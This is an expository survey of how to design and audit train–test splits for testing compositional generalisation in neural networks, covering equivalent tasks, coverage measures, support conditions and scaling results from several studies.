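Studies of images have defined compositional generalisation inconsistently. Some use test pictures that share all but one of their attributes with a training picture, and others use pictures that share only one. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, made the number of shared attributes adjustable. Their networks name several attributes of what a picture shows, such as size, shape and colour, and an answer counts only if every attribute is right.

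The experimenter first marks some values of each attribute, say small, cube and blue, and then chooses a similarity index, *c*:

- With *c* = 2, training excludes only small blue cubes. Each of them still shares two attributes with some training picture, such as a small blue ball.
- With *c* = 1, training excludes every picture with two or more marked values, including small red cubes and large blue cubes. The nearest training picture to a small blue cube now shares only one attribute with it, as a small red ball does.
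- With *c* = 0, training excludes every marked value, so the network never sees anything small, blue or cubic. This tests extrapolation to unknown values, which is a different ability.

Whether *c* is 2 or 1 matters because a network may learn two attributes as a single unit. If it treats "small cube" as one thing, it can recognise a small blue cube after seeing small red cubes, so it passes with *c* = 2. With *c* = 1, it has never seen a small cube and has to recognise size and shape separately.

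The method also takes little compute. A common alternative withholds combinations of two attributes at a time and trains a new network for each pair, so a dataset with six attributes needs 15 networks. Camposampiero and colleagues remove the combinations for all pairs at once and train one network. Scores averaged 11.6% lower than with the pairwise method, partly because the split withholds more data, but the same designs did well and badly under both methods.

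They trained more than 5,000 networks on six image datasets, with three seeds per design, and kept the amount and variety of training data constant across settings. No network generalised with *c* = 0, and almost all had perfect accuracy on familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with *c*. On two of the datasets, most networks got close to 100% when *c* was 2 or more but did poorly when it was 1. Testing only with *c* at 2 or more would have suggested that these networks could recombine attributes.

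Accuracy also depended on the design of the network. ResNet-18, a standard image network, got 11.3% of pictures with new combinations right on I-RAVEN and 24.7% on CLEVR. When Camposampiero and colleagues gave each attribute its own first layer and shared the rest of the network, the scores rose to 66.2% and 54.3%, with at most 16% more parameters. This is evidence that mixing attributes early in the network caused much of the failure, though a large part of it remained.

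Their method applies to attributes of pictures, but an experimenter can adapt it to tasks that all have the same form. A task in the worked suite has three slots, for the first test, the connective and the second test. Suppose the marked values are "same colour" in the first slot, "And" in the second and "different shape" in the third:

| Similarity index | Tasks withheld | Tasks left for training |
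|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 ("same colour And different shape") | 31 |
| 1 | 8 (all those with two or more marked values) | 24 |
| 0 | 23 (all those with any marked value) | 9, none of which uses And |

Compound divergence suits graphs of varying shapes better because they don't have fixed slots. The index also depends on how tasks are written. Whether it is 2 or 1, "different shape And same colour" stays in the training set, even though it means the same as the task that the experimenter was most careful to withhold.

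## Checking the split for repeated functions and skewed coverage

"Same colour And different shape" and "different shape And same colour" describe the same task. If an experimenter trains a network on the second and holds out the first for testing, the network can pass by ignoring word order. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call the relation between two such combinations composition equivalence. Two combinations are equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set.

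### Fourteen functions under 32 names

Every answer in the worked suite depends only on whether the colours match and whether the shapes match. This gives four cases, so a person can write each task as four yes-or-no answers and look for duplicates.

| What the task depends on | Functions | Names for each | Names in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, as in "same colour And different shape" | 8 | 2 | 16 |
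| One feature, as in "same colour Or same colour" | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Nothing: the answer is always "yes" | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing: the answer is always "no" | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | | 32 |

Four yes-or-no answers allow 16 functions. The suite lacks the function that is true when exactly one feature matches, and its opposite.

The 16 names that use both features form eight pairs of twins, which differ only in word order. If the experimenter withholds eight of these names at random, the twin of any withheld name has an 8/15 (53%) chance of being in training, since eight of the other 15 names are. A network that ignores word order, and guesses when the twin is withheld too, would average about 77%. Only 70 of the 12,870 possible splits keep every pair of twins together, so a random draw does so about once in 184 tries. Withholding one name at a time, as Yang and colleagues did with COG's tasks,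 would always leave the twin in training.

Compound divergence doesn't solve this problem, because it compares how tasks are written and not what they compute.

### Letter tables and string functions

Pruthi and colleagues measured how much equivalence raises scores. They built two sets of six operators. Each task applies two to six different operators from one set, one after another, to a string of six different letters. Each set therefore gives 30 tasks of length 2 and 720 of length 6, and the length-6 tasks are all the orders of the same six operators.

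In the first set, each operator is a random table that replaces every letter with a different one. Two sequences of such tables almost never compute the same function, and the researchers found no duplicates when they ran every pair on 1,000 strings.

The second set consists of ordinary string functions: sort the letters, shift each letter one place along the alphabet, keep only the vowels, return the most common letter, join two strings, or join them and drop repeated letters. These overlap in many ways. Sorting a string doesn't change its most common letter, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so "sort, then take the most common letter" gives the same result as the reverse order. Other pairs match only on some inputs. Sorting and shifting give the same result in either order unless the string contains a "z", which shifts to "a". The two orders therefore agree on 20/26, or 77%, of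 strings.

They trained small transformers, with three layers and six attention heads, on 100,000 examples. Direct models trained on final answers only, and step-by-step models also trained on the result of each operator. In the main experiments, each network trained on a random 80% of the tasks of one length, then faced the other 20%. All the networks learned the training tasks, with 90–100% accuracy on new strings. On withheld tasks, the results depended on the operators and on whether the sequences included identity operators, which do nothing:

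| Operators | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|
| Letter tables | 0% at every length | Near perfect |
| Letter tables and identity | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| String functions | Substantial, especially at lengths 4 to 6 | Near perfect |
| String functions and identity | Near perfect | Near perfect |

Where direct models did well, they scored 70–100%. A transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads showed a similar pattern. When test lengths differed from training lengths, direct models failed completely on letter tables and did well on string functions only at lengths close to the training length. Step-by-step models did better, but they also got worse as the difference in length grew.

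### Identity padding

Experimenters pad tasks of different lengths to a common size with identity operators. Pruthi and colleagues padded every sequence to seven slots and put the identity operators in any position. A task with six real operators therefore has seven versions, one for each slot the identity can occupy. This gives 5,040 sequences, but still only 720 different functions for the letter tables.

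After a random 80/20 split, a withheld sequence has on average 4.8 of its six equivalents in training, and the chance that it has none is about 0.006%. Networks needed to train on four or five versions of a task before they got the others right, and a random split usually provides that many. The jump from 0% to near perfect therefore shows that the networks learned to skip a token that does nothing. Pruthi and colleagues think this kind of padding helps explain why an earlier study by Ramesh and colleagues found some generalisation in direct models.

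Placing COGITAO's identity tokens at random might help networks handle longer sequences, but it would also create equivalent versions of the same task. An experimenter who does this has to keep all of those versions on the same side of the split.

### Equivalent tasks or merely similar ones

To vary the amount of equivalence, Pruthi and colleagues used the 720 string tasks of length 6. They ran each pair of tasks on 1,000 strings and linked the two if their outputs matched on at least 1% of them. Tasks connected by any chain of links formed a group, which gave 14 groups. (That this equals the number of functions in the worked suite is a coincidence.) They first put whole groups in training or test, then swapped members between the two sides so that more test tasks had a relative in training. These are the direct models' scores:

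| Test tasks with a group member in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Gemma-3-1B, a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the same kind of split, also did better as more groups were shared.

Half the test tasks shared an equivalence group with a training task, but overall accuracy was 10%, so the networks solved at most 20% of those tasks. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that shared equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for direct models, partly because some groups have only four to six members.

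The word "equivalence" is generous for a 1% match. Two tasks in a group may differ on 99% of strings, and two that are linked only through others may never match at all. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds:

| Match needed for a link | Accuracy, no groups shared | Accuracy, all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
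| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The researchers attribute the rise in the middle column to equivalent tasks that the stricter thresholds miss, which stay in training and inflate the score. But at the 95% threshold, every withheld task differs from every training task on more than 5% of strings, so each is a new function by the definition of equivalence. The networks still scored 84% on these tasks, only seven points less than with full sharing. Removing the equivalents made little difference, and accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers also removed tasks that were merely similar.

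This doesn't mean that the direct models were recombining operators. A network that treats each withheld task as the most similar task it trained on can be right only as often as the two tasks match, which is less than the threshold. From 25% upwards, every score in the middle column is below its threshold: 8%, 28%, 68% and 84%. The 4% in the first row is slightly above its threshold of 1%, but the same condition gave 0.4% in the other series, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence. The whole column is consistent with networks that reuse answers from a similar task.

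An experimenter could check whether a network copies answers from similar training tasks by scoring a withheld task separately on the strings where its answer differs from all of theirs. A network that copies answers would get all of these strings wrong.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that sequences in the same group tend to end with the same operators. For example, most sequences in one group end with "join and drop repeated letters" followed by "join". Withholding a whole group can therefore remove most sequences with that ending from training, so part of the collapse may come from this rather than from the change in similarity.

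The letter tables give cleaner evidence because unrelated sequences of tables produce outputs with almost nothing in common. With these tables, adding exact equivalents through identity padding was enough to raise scores from 0% to near perfect.

### Can direct models compute new functions at all?

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on compositions that produce a new function. Their 0% on letter tables supports this for their training setup, in which each network trained on only one length. At length 2, that meant 24 tasks, and no operator ever appeared by itself. In CTL++, Csordás and colleagues included every lookup table by itself in training, and direct models solved many new combinations.

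The tasks in Marincat's *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) apply up to three arithmetic operations, described in English, to a number from 0 to 16. Each operation multiplies by one number, adds another, and takes the remainder after division by 17. Any sequence of these operations is equivalent to a single operation of the same kind, so only 16 × 17 = 272 functions are possible, while 12 operations can form up to 1,728 sequences of three. Marincat withheld some sequences from training, but many of them computed the same function as a training sequence. After the main analysis, Marincat separately scored the withheld sequences whose functions did not appear in training.

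The networks consist of four copies of a small language model that pass messages down a line. Each copy can read only its own step of the task in one version, and every step in the other. On three-step tasks with new functions, where guessing would score 6%, the networks with restricted copies scored 55–91%. Those with unrestricted copies scored 5–9%, except for one that reached 83%.

So networks can compute new functions without training on every intermediate result, at least when each step has its own processor. The restricted networks had other help too. Marincat gave them an extra signal on the messages during the first half of training, and about a third of the training examples used one operation or none. Having equivalent sequences in training also doesn't guarantee a good score. Nine of the ten unrestricted networks stayed close to guessing on the withheld sequences as a whole, including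 those that repeated a trained function.

### What should count as new

Most benchmarks treat a combination as unseen if its sequence of operators was absent from training. Pruthi and colleagues argue that it should count as unseen only if it computes a function that no training combination computes.

Applied strictly, this rule would exclude some useful tests. The nested version of the worked suite, which tests productivity, adds 2,560 names to the original 32. At any depth of nesting, the answer depends only on whether the colours match and whether the shapes match, so there are at most 16 functions, and 14 of them occur in training. Only 32 of the 2,560 new names refer to either of the other two. An example is "(same colour And same shape) Or (different colour And different shape)", which is true when both features match or neither does.

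The other 2,528 names repeat a trained function, but this can be hard to recognise. For example, "(Different shape Or same colour) And same colour" reduces to "same colour", and ignoring word order is not enough to show this. Repeated functions spoil a test when a simple rule, such as ignoring order or skipping an identity token, leads from the new name to the old function. An experimenter should look for such a rule and measure how well it scores, as with any other shortcut.

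### Repeated functions in real programs

Programmers often write the same function in different ways. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, includes several solutions to each problem, and one of its tasks is to predict a program's output. Pruthi and colleagues used this task to look for the effect in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. They added four of the six solutions to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the problems, while keeping the number of examples the same.

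Accuracy rose substantially as more problems were included in the data, but only slightly on problems that were left out. The pattern remained when random strings replaced the function names, so the model was not just linking names to outputs. Accuracy improved on a few problems even though none of their solutions were in the data.

The experiment shows that a split by program, with solutions to the same problem on both sides, gives a higher score than a split by problem. It is less controlled than the string experiments because solutions to the same problem may resemble each other in their code as well as in what they compute. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the difference.

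### Measuring skewed coverage

A withheld task can compute a new function and still be unfair, if training rarely showed its operators where the test puts them. Pruthi and colleagues measure this module coverage in two ways. The position-wise measure compares how often each operator fills each position. If *p_j(i)* is operator *i*'s share of position *j* in training and *q_j(i)* its share at test, then for tasks of length *k*

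$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i} q_j(i)\,\ln\frac{q_j(i)}{p_j(i)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose there are two operators, and one of them comes first in 50% of training tasks and 90% of test tasks. The divergence for the first position is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

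A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the tasks have two steps and the second position is the same in both sets, the average is 0.18.

The measure is deliberately asymmetric. If one operator came first in 90% of training examples but 50% of test examples, the divergence would be 0.51, because another operator would often come first at test after rarely doing so in training. If an operator never fills a position in training but does at test, the divergence is infinite.

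The pairwise measure applies the same calculation to neighbouring operators, comparing how often each ordered pair, such as "sort, shift", occurs in the two sets. Keysers and colleagues' atom divergence does not detect either problem, because it counts how often an operator occurs but not where.

Pruthi and colleagues produced skewed splits by giving half the operators at each position a higher weight in training and the other half a higher weight at test. At the strongest setting, the favoured operators had 220 times the weight of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise divergence grew, for both sets of operators and for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster on string functions, where equivalences gave the networks shortcuts to learn. Step-by-step models with absolute position codes lost more accuracy than those with relative codes.

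When the operators were string functions, accuracy fell as the pairwise divergence grew, but with letter tables it held up until some pairs had almost disappeared from training.

Skewed sampling also draws the same few tasks repeatedly. Among 360 sampled tasks, the number of distinct tasks fell from 360 with no skew to 50 at the strongest setting. The researchers therefore trained other networks on equally few distinct tasks without skew. On string functions, lower diversity explained part of the drop in performance, but skew still had a significant effect. On letter tables, skew explained nearly all of the drop.

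Coverage and equivalence also interact. On padded letter tables, direct models with absolute position codes stopped improving once about half the test tasks had equivalents in training, and most of their errors were on tasks that began with the identity operator. On string functions, step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On letter tables without identity operators, which have no equivalences to exploit, their final and step-by-step scores were identical. Experimenters who train on intermediate results should also score them.

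All of this work uses sequences, and Pruthi and colleagues leave open how it carries over to trees and graphs. A natural adaptation would replace positions with slots, such as "the condition of a Switch", and neighbouring pairs with links between operators. The theory of compositional generalisation addresses the separate question of how much coverage a network needs to generalise.

### An audit for suites of task graphs

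An experimenter can check a suite before training anything, since the program that computes the answers can run every task on the same inputs.

1. **Build a shared pool of inputs.** Include trials from every task's own generator, because a purely random pool can miss rare cases. In the worked suite, both features match in only 1% of random trials, so 100 random trials miss this case 37% of the time. An auditor would then count eight functions instead of 14.
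2. **Run every task on the whole pool** and store its list of answers. Where a question has no valid answer, store "invalid" as the answer.
3. **Group tasks with identical lists.** A computer can do this by sorting the lists, without comparing every pair of tasks.
4. **Look for close relatives.** Calculate how often tasks from different groups agree, and compare this with the agreement expected by chance.
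5. **Put each group entirely in training or entirely in test.**
6. **Recalculate coverage,** because moving whole groups can skew it.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 grid puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts, each with a program that computes the answer. To find duplicates, they ran each program on the inputs of puzzles from other concepts. They treated two puzzles as duplicates if each program reproduced the other's outputs on every input, and they replaced the five duplicate pairs they found. This check can't miss a true duplicate, because a single mismatch proves that two tasks differ. Matching outputs, however many, only make it likely that two tasks are the same, so the check may flag different programs as duplicates.

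Pruthi and colleagues' 1% threshold won't work in step 4 for yes-or-no tasks. Lei and colleagues balance the answers in iWISDM, so two unrelated yes-or-no tasks can agree about half the time. In the worked suite, if the four cases are equally common, a threshold of either 1% or 75% links all 14 functions into one group. "Same colour And same shape" agrees with "same colour" in three of the four cases, as does "same colour Or same shape", and similar overlaps link the rest of the suite. An experimenter with such tasks should group only exact matches, then separately score the trials on which closely related functions disagree.

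Agreement near 0% also needs attention. "Different colour And different shape" is the opposite of "same colour Or same shape", so a network that has learned one function can get the other by reversing its answer.

Some suites can be checked for repeated functions with algebra instead of shared inputs. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) describes a suite built on sequences of reversible moves whose order matters. The researchers simplify each sequence with the rules for combining moves, then check whether any simplified test sequence also occurs in training. Their final split had no overlap. An earlier prototype had overlap on three of five checks, so they stopped using it as evidence.

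The same can be done on paper for one of COGITAO's C3 tests of three-step sequences, in which Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues use "translate up", "rotate" and "mirror horizontally". If a transformation may follow itself, there are 27 three-step tasks. Seven of them repeat a trained function:

- "Up, mirror, mirror" moves the object up, in any of its three orders.
- "Rotate, mirror, mirror" and "mirror, mirror, rotate" rotate it.
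- "Mirror, mirror, mirror" and "rotate, mirror, rotate" mirror it.

A network that solved only these tasks would score 26%. The reported averages of 4–8% cover five experiments, so a 26% score on this one would add about five points to the average. An experimenter would need to score the other 20 tasks separately before treating the average as a sign of productivity.

### A suite with a narrow filter

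In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), one network sees examples of a rule for changing coloured grids and sends an eight-symbol message to a second network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each rule is a sequence of up to three operations from a set of 30. The generator discards a sequence if it leaves five of six sample grids unchanged. This light check removes sequences that do nothing but misses those that repeat another sequence's function.

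Capone withheld 212 pairs and 300 triples, then audited them. Capone varied the training data by rotating or reflecting all the grids in an example and permuting their colours, and the audit also had to account for this. Rotating every grid by 90 degrees, for example, turns a rule that makes objects fall downwards into one that makes them fall sideways. Rotating the grids for a training rule could therefore produce a withheld rule.

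For each withheld sequence, Capone searched for a training sequence that computed the same function under some rotation, reflection or permutation of colours. The comparison used 19 grids designed to tell operations apart and 2,000 random ones. Only 6 of the 212 withheld pairs and 100 of the 300 withheld triples computed a new function, and all six pairs occurred inside a training triple. Capone therefore tested composition only on the 100 new triples, where the networks solved 19.1% of trials with one training method and 15.8% with another.

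### A clean split of the worked suite

For the 16 two-feature names, an experimenter can keep twins together and balance coverage at the same time. Each entry here stands for both word orders:

| Training | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Same colour Or same shape | Same colour And same shape |
| Different colour Or different shape | Different colour And different shape |
| Same colour And different shape | Same colour Or different shape |
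| Different colour And same shape | Different colour Or same shape |

Each test appears in two of the four rows on both sides of the split, and so do And and Or. Every pairing of a colour test with a shape test occurs in training. Both coverage measures are therefore zero, and no withheld name refers to the same function as a name in training.

However, each withheld task still has its opposite in training. The experimenter can withhold opposites together, but the two-feature training tasks then lack a combination needed for the test. For example, withholding "same colour And same shape", "same colour And different shape" and their opposites leaves no two-feature training task that combines "same colour" with And. One-feature tasks such as "same colour And same colour" can fill that gap, although their second condition adds nothing.

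## How much of the task space training must cover

A split can pass the audit for repeated functions and still be unfair, because the training tasks may not determine the correct answers to the withheld ones. If two rules fit every training trial and disagree only at test, the training data provide no evidence for choosing the correct rule over the other.

### When training settles the missing answers

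Suppose a network sees an object on a coloured background and has to say how many cells the object should move. The operators Step, Jump and Leap move it 1, 2 and 4 cells. The background is a context that adds 0 cells if it is red, 1 if it is green and 3 if it is blue. The network learns only the totals, and the experimenter trains it on five of the nine combinations, which could form a cross:

| Cross | Red | Green | Blue |
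|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Jump | 2 | ? | ? |
| Leap | 4 | ? | ? |

or a block with one cell to the side:

| Block | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 2 | ? |
| Jump | 2 | 3 | ? |
| Leap | ? | ? | 7 |

If the network adds the two moves together, the cross determines every missing cell. On red, Jump goes one cell further than Step, so it must also do so on green, which makes Jump on green 3. The block determines none of its missing cells. Leap on blue is 7, which could be 4 + 3, 5 + 2 or 7 + 0, so Leap on red could be 4, 5 or 7. All three fit the training data perfectly.

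In both training sets, every component that occurs at test also occurs somewhere in training, a condition that *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) calls compositional support. Only the cross meets the stricter condition of connected support, from *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023), which requires that no group of components occurs only with each other, as Leap and blue do in the block. Linking three operators and three contexts takes at least five combinations, so the cross is as small as a connected set can be. The position-wise KL measure gives the block better coverage than the cross (0.22 nats against 0.92) because it counts operators and contexts separately.

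Connected support helps only a learner that assumes the right way of combining the parts. If the learner doesn't assume that moves add up, Jump on green could be any number, even with the cross. Wiedemer and colleagues make the assumption explicit and prove that if a network combines its parts in the same way as the program that made the data, and matches that program perfectly on a training set with enough support, it also matches it on every other combination.

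They tested this on networks that draw two small, sometimes overlapping figures from their position, shape, size and colour. One design draws each figure separately and lays one over the other, while the other draws the whole picture at once. Each network trained on 100,000 pictures. In the cross, one figure keeps a nearly fixed form while the other varies. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and below 0 if the network does worse than always drawing the average picture.

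| Design | Training pictures | R² over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture at once | Random | 0.93 |
| Whole picture at once | Cross | −0.50 |
| Separate figures | Cross | 0.95 |
| Separate figures | Cross with some positions missing | 0.90 |
| Separate figures | Only pairs of very similar figures | 0.59 |

The random pictures show that the whole-picture network could learn the data, but nothing in its design made it treat the figures as independent. When some positions were missing from training, the separate-figures network made its errors at exactly those positions.

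In the last row, the figures always overlap so much that parts of the one behind never show. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a condition called sufficient support, under which training must show enough of each part to reconstruct it. The And operator can also hide an input, because if the first test is false, the answer is "no" whatever the second test gives. A training set therefore needs trials where each test decides the answer. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, as a version of the separate-figures network that breaks the sufficient-support condition still scored 0.98.

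### How memorised pairs distort a sum

Ordinary networks don't have the right way of combining parts built in. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out what happens in this case for kernel models, which have fixed internal features and learn only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel models under some conditions.

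In Lippl and Stachenfeld's additive task, the model sees two items with hidden values from −4 to 4 and must give their sum. In the simplest version, training contains every pair that includes a 0, which is 17 of the 81 pairs. The model has features for each item and for the pair as a whole. Lippl and Stachenfeld measure how strongly it encodes each of these with a number called salience. The saliences add up to 1, so they could be, for example, 0.4 for each item and 0.2 for the pair.

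1. In training, "3 and 0" has to give 3. By symmetry the 0 contributes nothing, so the model can take an amount *a* from the item 3 and the remaining 3 − *a* from the pair "3 and 0".
2. Gradient descent, starting from zero weights, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each contribution costs its square divided by the salience of its feature, so the total cost is *a*²/0.4 + (3 − *a*)²/0.2.
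3. This cost is lowest at *a* = 2. The model credits the item 3 with 2 and the pair with 1.
4. In the same way, it credits the item 4 with 2.67 and the pair "4 and 0" with 1.33.
5. At test, "3 and 4" is a new pair with no weight of its own. The model adds 2 and 2.67 and answers 4.67 instead of 7.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The model gets every training answer right, but part of each answer depends on having seen that particular pair. For training sets built like this one, they prove that the model multiplies every withheld sum by

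$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

Here *S* is the salience of a single item and *p* is the number of values that training pairs with everything. If the model had no features for pairs, *S* would be 0.5 and *m* would be 1.

| Values that training pairs with everything | Training pairs | *m* if *S* = 0.4 | *m* if *S* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 of 81 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | 45 of 81 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
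| −2 to 2 | 65 of 81 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Wider coverage helps because an item's feature is used in every pair that contains the item, while a pair's feature is used only for that pair. Exact scoring can make the leak look like a total failure. At *m* = 0.67, for example, rounding the model's answers to whole numbers makes every withheld sum beyond ±1 wrong, even though the model puts all the sums in the right order.

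Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained image networks on pairs of pictures of digits or everyday objects. The networks' answers on withheld pairs shrank towards zero as the theory predicts, and they shrank less with larger training sets. Placing two digits further apart, which made a convolutional network encode them more separately, also reduced the shrinkage. The theory also predicts that the range of values in training makes no difference, but in one condition the networks did worse when the test went beyond that range.

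These kernel models can't generalise correctly on some tasks. With two components, a model's output for a new pair is always one number for the first component plus one number for the second. For example, the task might be to judge whether two colours match, with red–red, blue–blue, red–blue and blue–red withheld from training. The outputs for the two matching pairs then add up to the same total as the outputs for the two mismatched pairs, so the model can't separate them. Lippl and Stachenfeld draw the same conclusion for a task that requires inferring that A goes with C after learning that A goes with B and B with C.

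### A shortcut through the context

Contextual tasks, including the Switch tasks in COG and iWISDM, invite a different error. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's version, the model sees a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature determines the answer, and in context 2 the second does. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest split withholds every trial in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1:

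| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Category 1 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| Category 1 | Category 2 | 1 | 2 | Training |
| Category 2 | Category 2 | 2 | 2 | Training |
| Category 2 | Category 1 | 2 | 1 | Test |

A model that ignores both features and answers "1" in context 1 and "2" in context 2 gets two thirds of the training trials right. It can memorise the rest, but the same shortcut gives the wrong answer on every test trial.

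A kernel model can learn the correct rule, because training pairs every context with every value of each feature, and features for these pairs are enough to express it. Yet each kernel model scored either 100% or 0%. On the hardest split, only models that encoded pairs strongly relative to single components succeeded. With only four of the 36 feature pairs withheld, the context alone predicts just 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded. The image networks behaved similarly, scoring above chance on the easier splits and below chance on the hardest.

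A score below chance therefore suggests a shortcut. Before training, an experimenter can check a split of Switch tasks by calculating how often the condition alone predicts the training answers.

### More data or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the amount of training data from its variety. Their networks, mostly ResNet-50s trained from scratch, predict two attributes of an image, such as a digit and its colour. Each attribute has *n* values, and each value appears in training with *k* values of the other attribute.

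When each attribute had three values and training paired each value with two values of the other attribute, accuracy was near 100% on trained combinations but fell by 27–95% on new ones. Accuracy on digits fell by about 78%, while every dataset had some attribute that fell by only 3–17%. In a test with four times as many pictures, the gap between trained and new combinations was still 60–80%. However, that test paired each value with only one other, so a digit might appear in only one colour. A network could then label every training picture correctly by using colour to identify the digit, however many pictures there were. The test therefore shows that more data can't repair a disconnected training set, but it is weaker evidence about connected ones.

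Variety helped much more. Uselis and colleagues describe three stages, according to the share of combinations in training:

| Combinations in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | About chance |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the last stage, the network's internal code for a picture was close to a sum of one code for each attribute. Uselis and colleagues prove that two partners per value are enough if the codes are exact sums. For two attributes with ten values each, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. Those 20 combinations are also connected if they are laid out along the diagonal of the grid. The networks needed far more combinations because they had to develop such codes first. The accuracies are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its test score.

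This may also explain why Tsarkov and colleagues kept getting better results on divergent splits of their question dataset as they added data. A larger sample of questions adds new combinations, which more pictures of red threes would not.

Training on the same share of combinations can also give very different results. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes robots that learn commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The training set always contained a third of the possible commands, but the vocabulary varied. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, the robots succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, they succeeded on 29%. The larger vocabulary gave them 60 training commands, about ten per verb, and the smaller one gave them 16, or four per verb.

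### Scaling up the number of tasks

Larger sets of tasks gave much better results in Redhardt, Akram and Schug's *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). Each task is a small network, which a program makes by adding up a few weight matrices from a fixed stock. Choosing 3 matrices from a stock of 16, for example, allows 560 selections. A plain feedforward network is trained to reproduce the small network's output, given an input and a description of the task. It gets fresh inputs throughout training, so it can run short of tasks but not of data for them.

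Performance on withheld tasks improved as the number of possible tasks grew, and some runs withheld at least 99% of them. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, though they had more capacity to memorise. With 16 matrices and three per task, R² on withheld tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six ways of describing the task, including one that gave only examples of inputs and outputs.

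Redhardt and colleagues then changed which tasks the training set contained:

- Leaving some matrices out of training hurt performance on withheld tasks.
- So did splitting the stock into groups that never mix. They prove that in this case different stocks of matrices can produce identical training data, so no network can be sure to find the right one.
- Using a few matrices much more often than the others did no harm.
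- Using a few matrices very rarely caused a noticeable drop.

They attribute the last drop to the small number of tasks that contain the rare matrices, since a network can memorise a handful of cases. Skewed training therefore mainly harms performance on the parts that appear rarely.

They also prove that a network can represent all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the stock, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially more. They leave open whether training is guaranteed to find the compact solution. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, are less optimistic about plain networks. In their theory, the data a plain network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while a network built from modules that match the task's parts avoids this growth. The modules didn't line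 up with the parts on their own, so they designed a learning rule to align them.

If each of *T* steps in a task has *D* options, there are *Dᵀ* possible tasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that some learner can generalise to all of them after training on about *D* ln(100*DT*) tasks chosen at random. With 28 options and five steps, that is 267 training tasks out of 17 million possible tasks.

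The logarithm follows from a simple count. The probability that a particular option never appears at a particular step in *n* sampled tasks is (1 − 1/*D*)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(100*DT*) at this value of *n*. There are *DT* such possible gaps, so the chance of any gap is at most 1%. The theorem assumes that the learner can use the examples to tell the options apart, and it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary network will do so.

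### How often each part must appear

Coverage depends on how many training examples contain each part, as well as on the number of tasks. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) measured how many examples of each part a recurrent network needs. They used finite-state transducers, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states and write a symbol at each move. They randomly sampled 2,800 of these machines, with 10 to 100 states, and generated at least 20,000 input-output string pairs for each. They used a random 80% of the pairs for training.

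The networks either learned a machine almost completely or failed on it, and the threshold was close to 400 training strings for each transition between states. A network with 300 hidden units per layer instead of 200 needed fewer, so this threshold doesn't apply to every network.

SCAN is an exception to the rule. Written as a transducer, it has 7,728 states, which by that rule is far too many to learn from about 20,000 examples, yet the networks learned a random split of it nearly perfectly. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that this is because a very small grammar generates SCAN, so each grammar rule has plenty of examples even though each state has few. Experimenters who count examples per part therefore need to choose parts that resemble the ones the network uses. In a suite of task graphs, operators and the links between them are a reasonable first guess.

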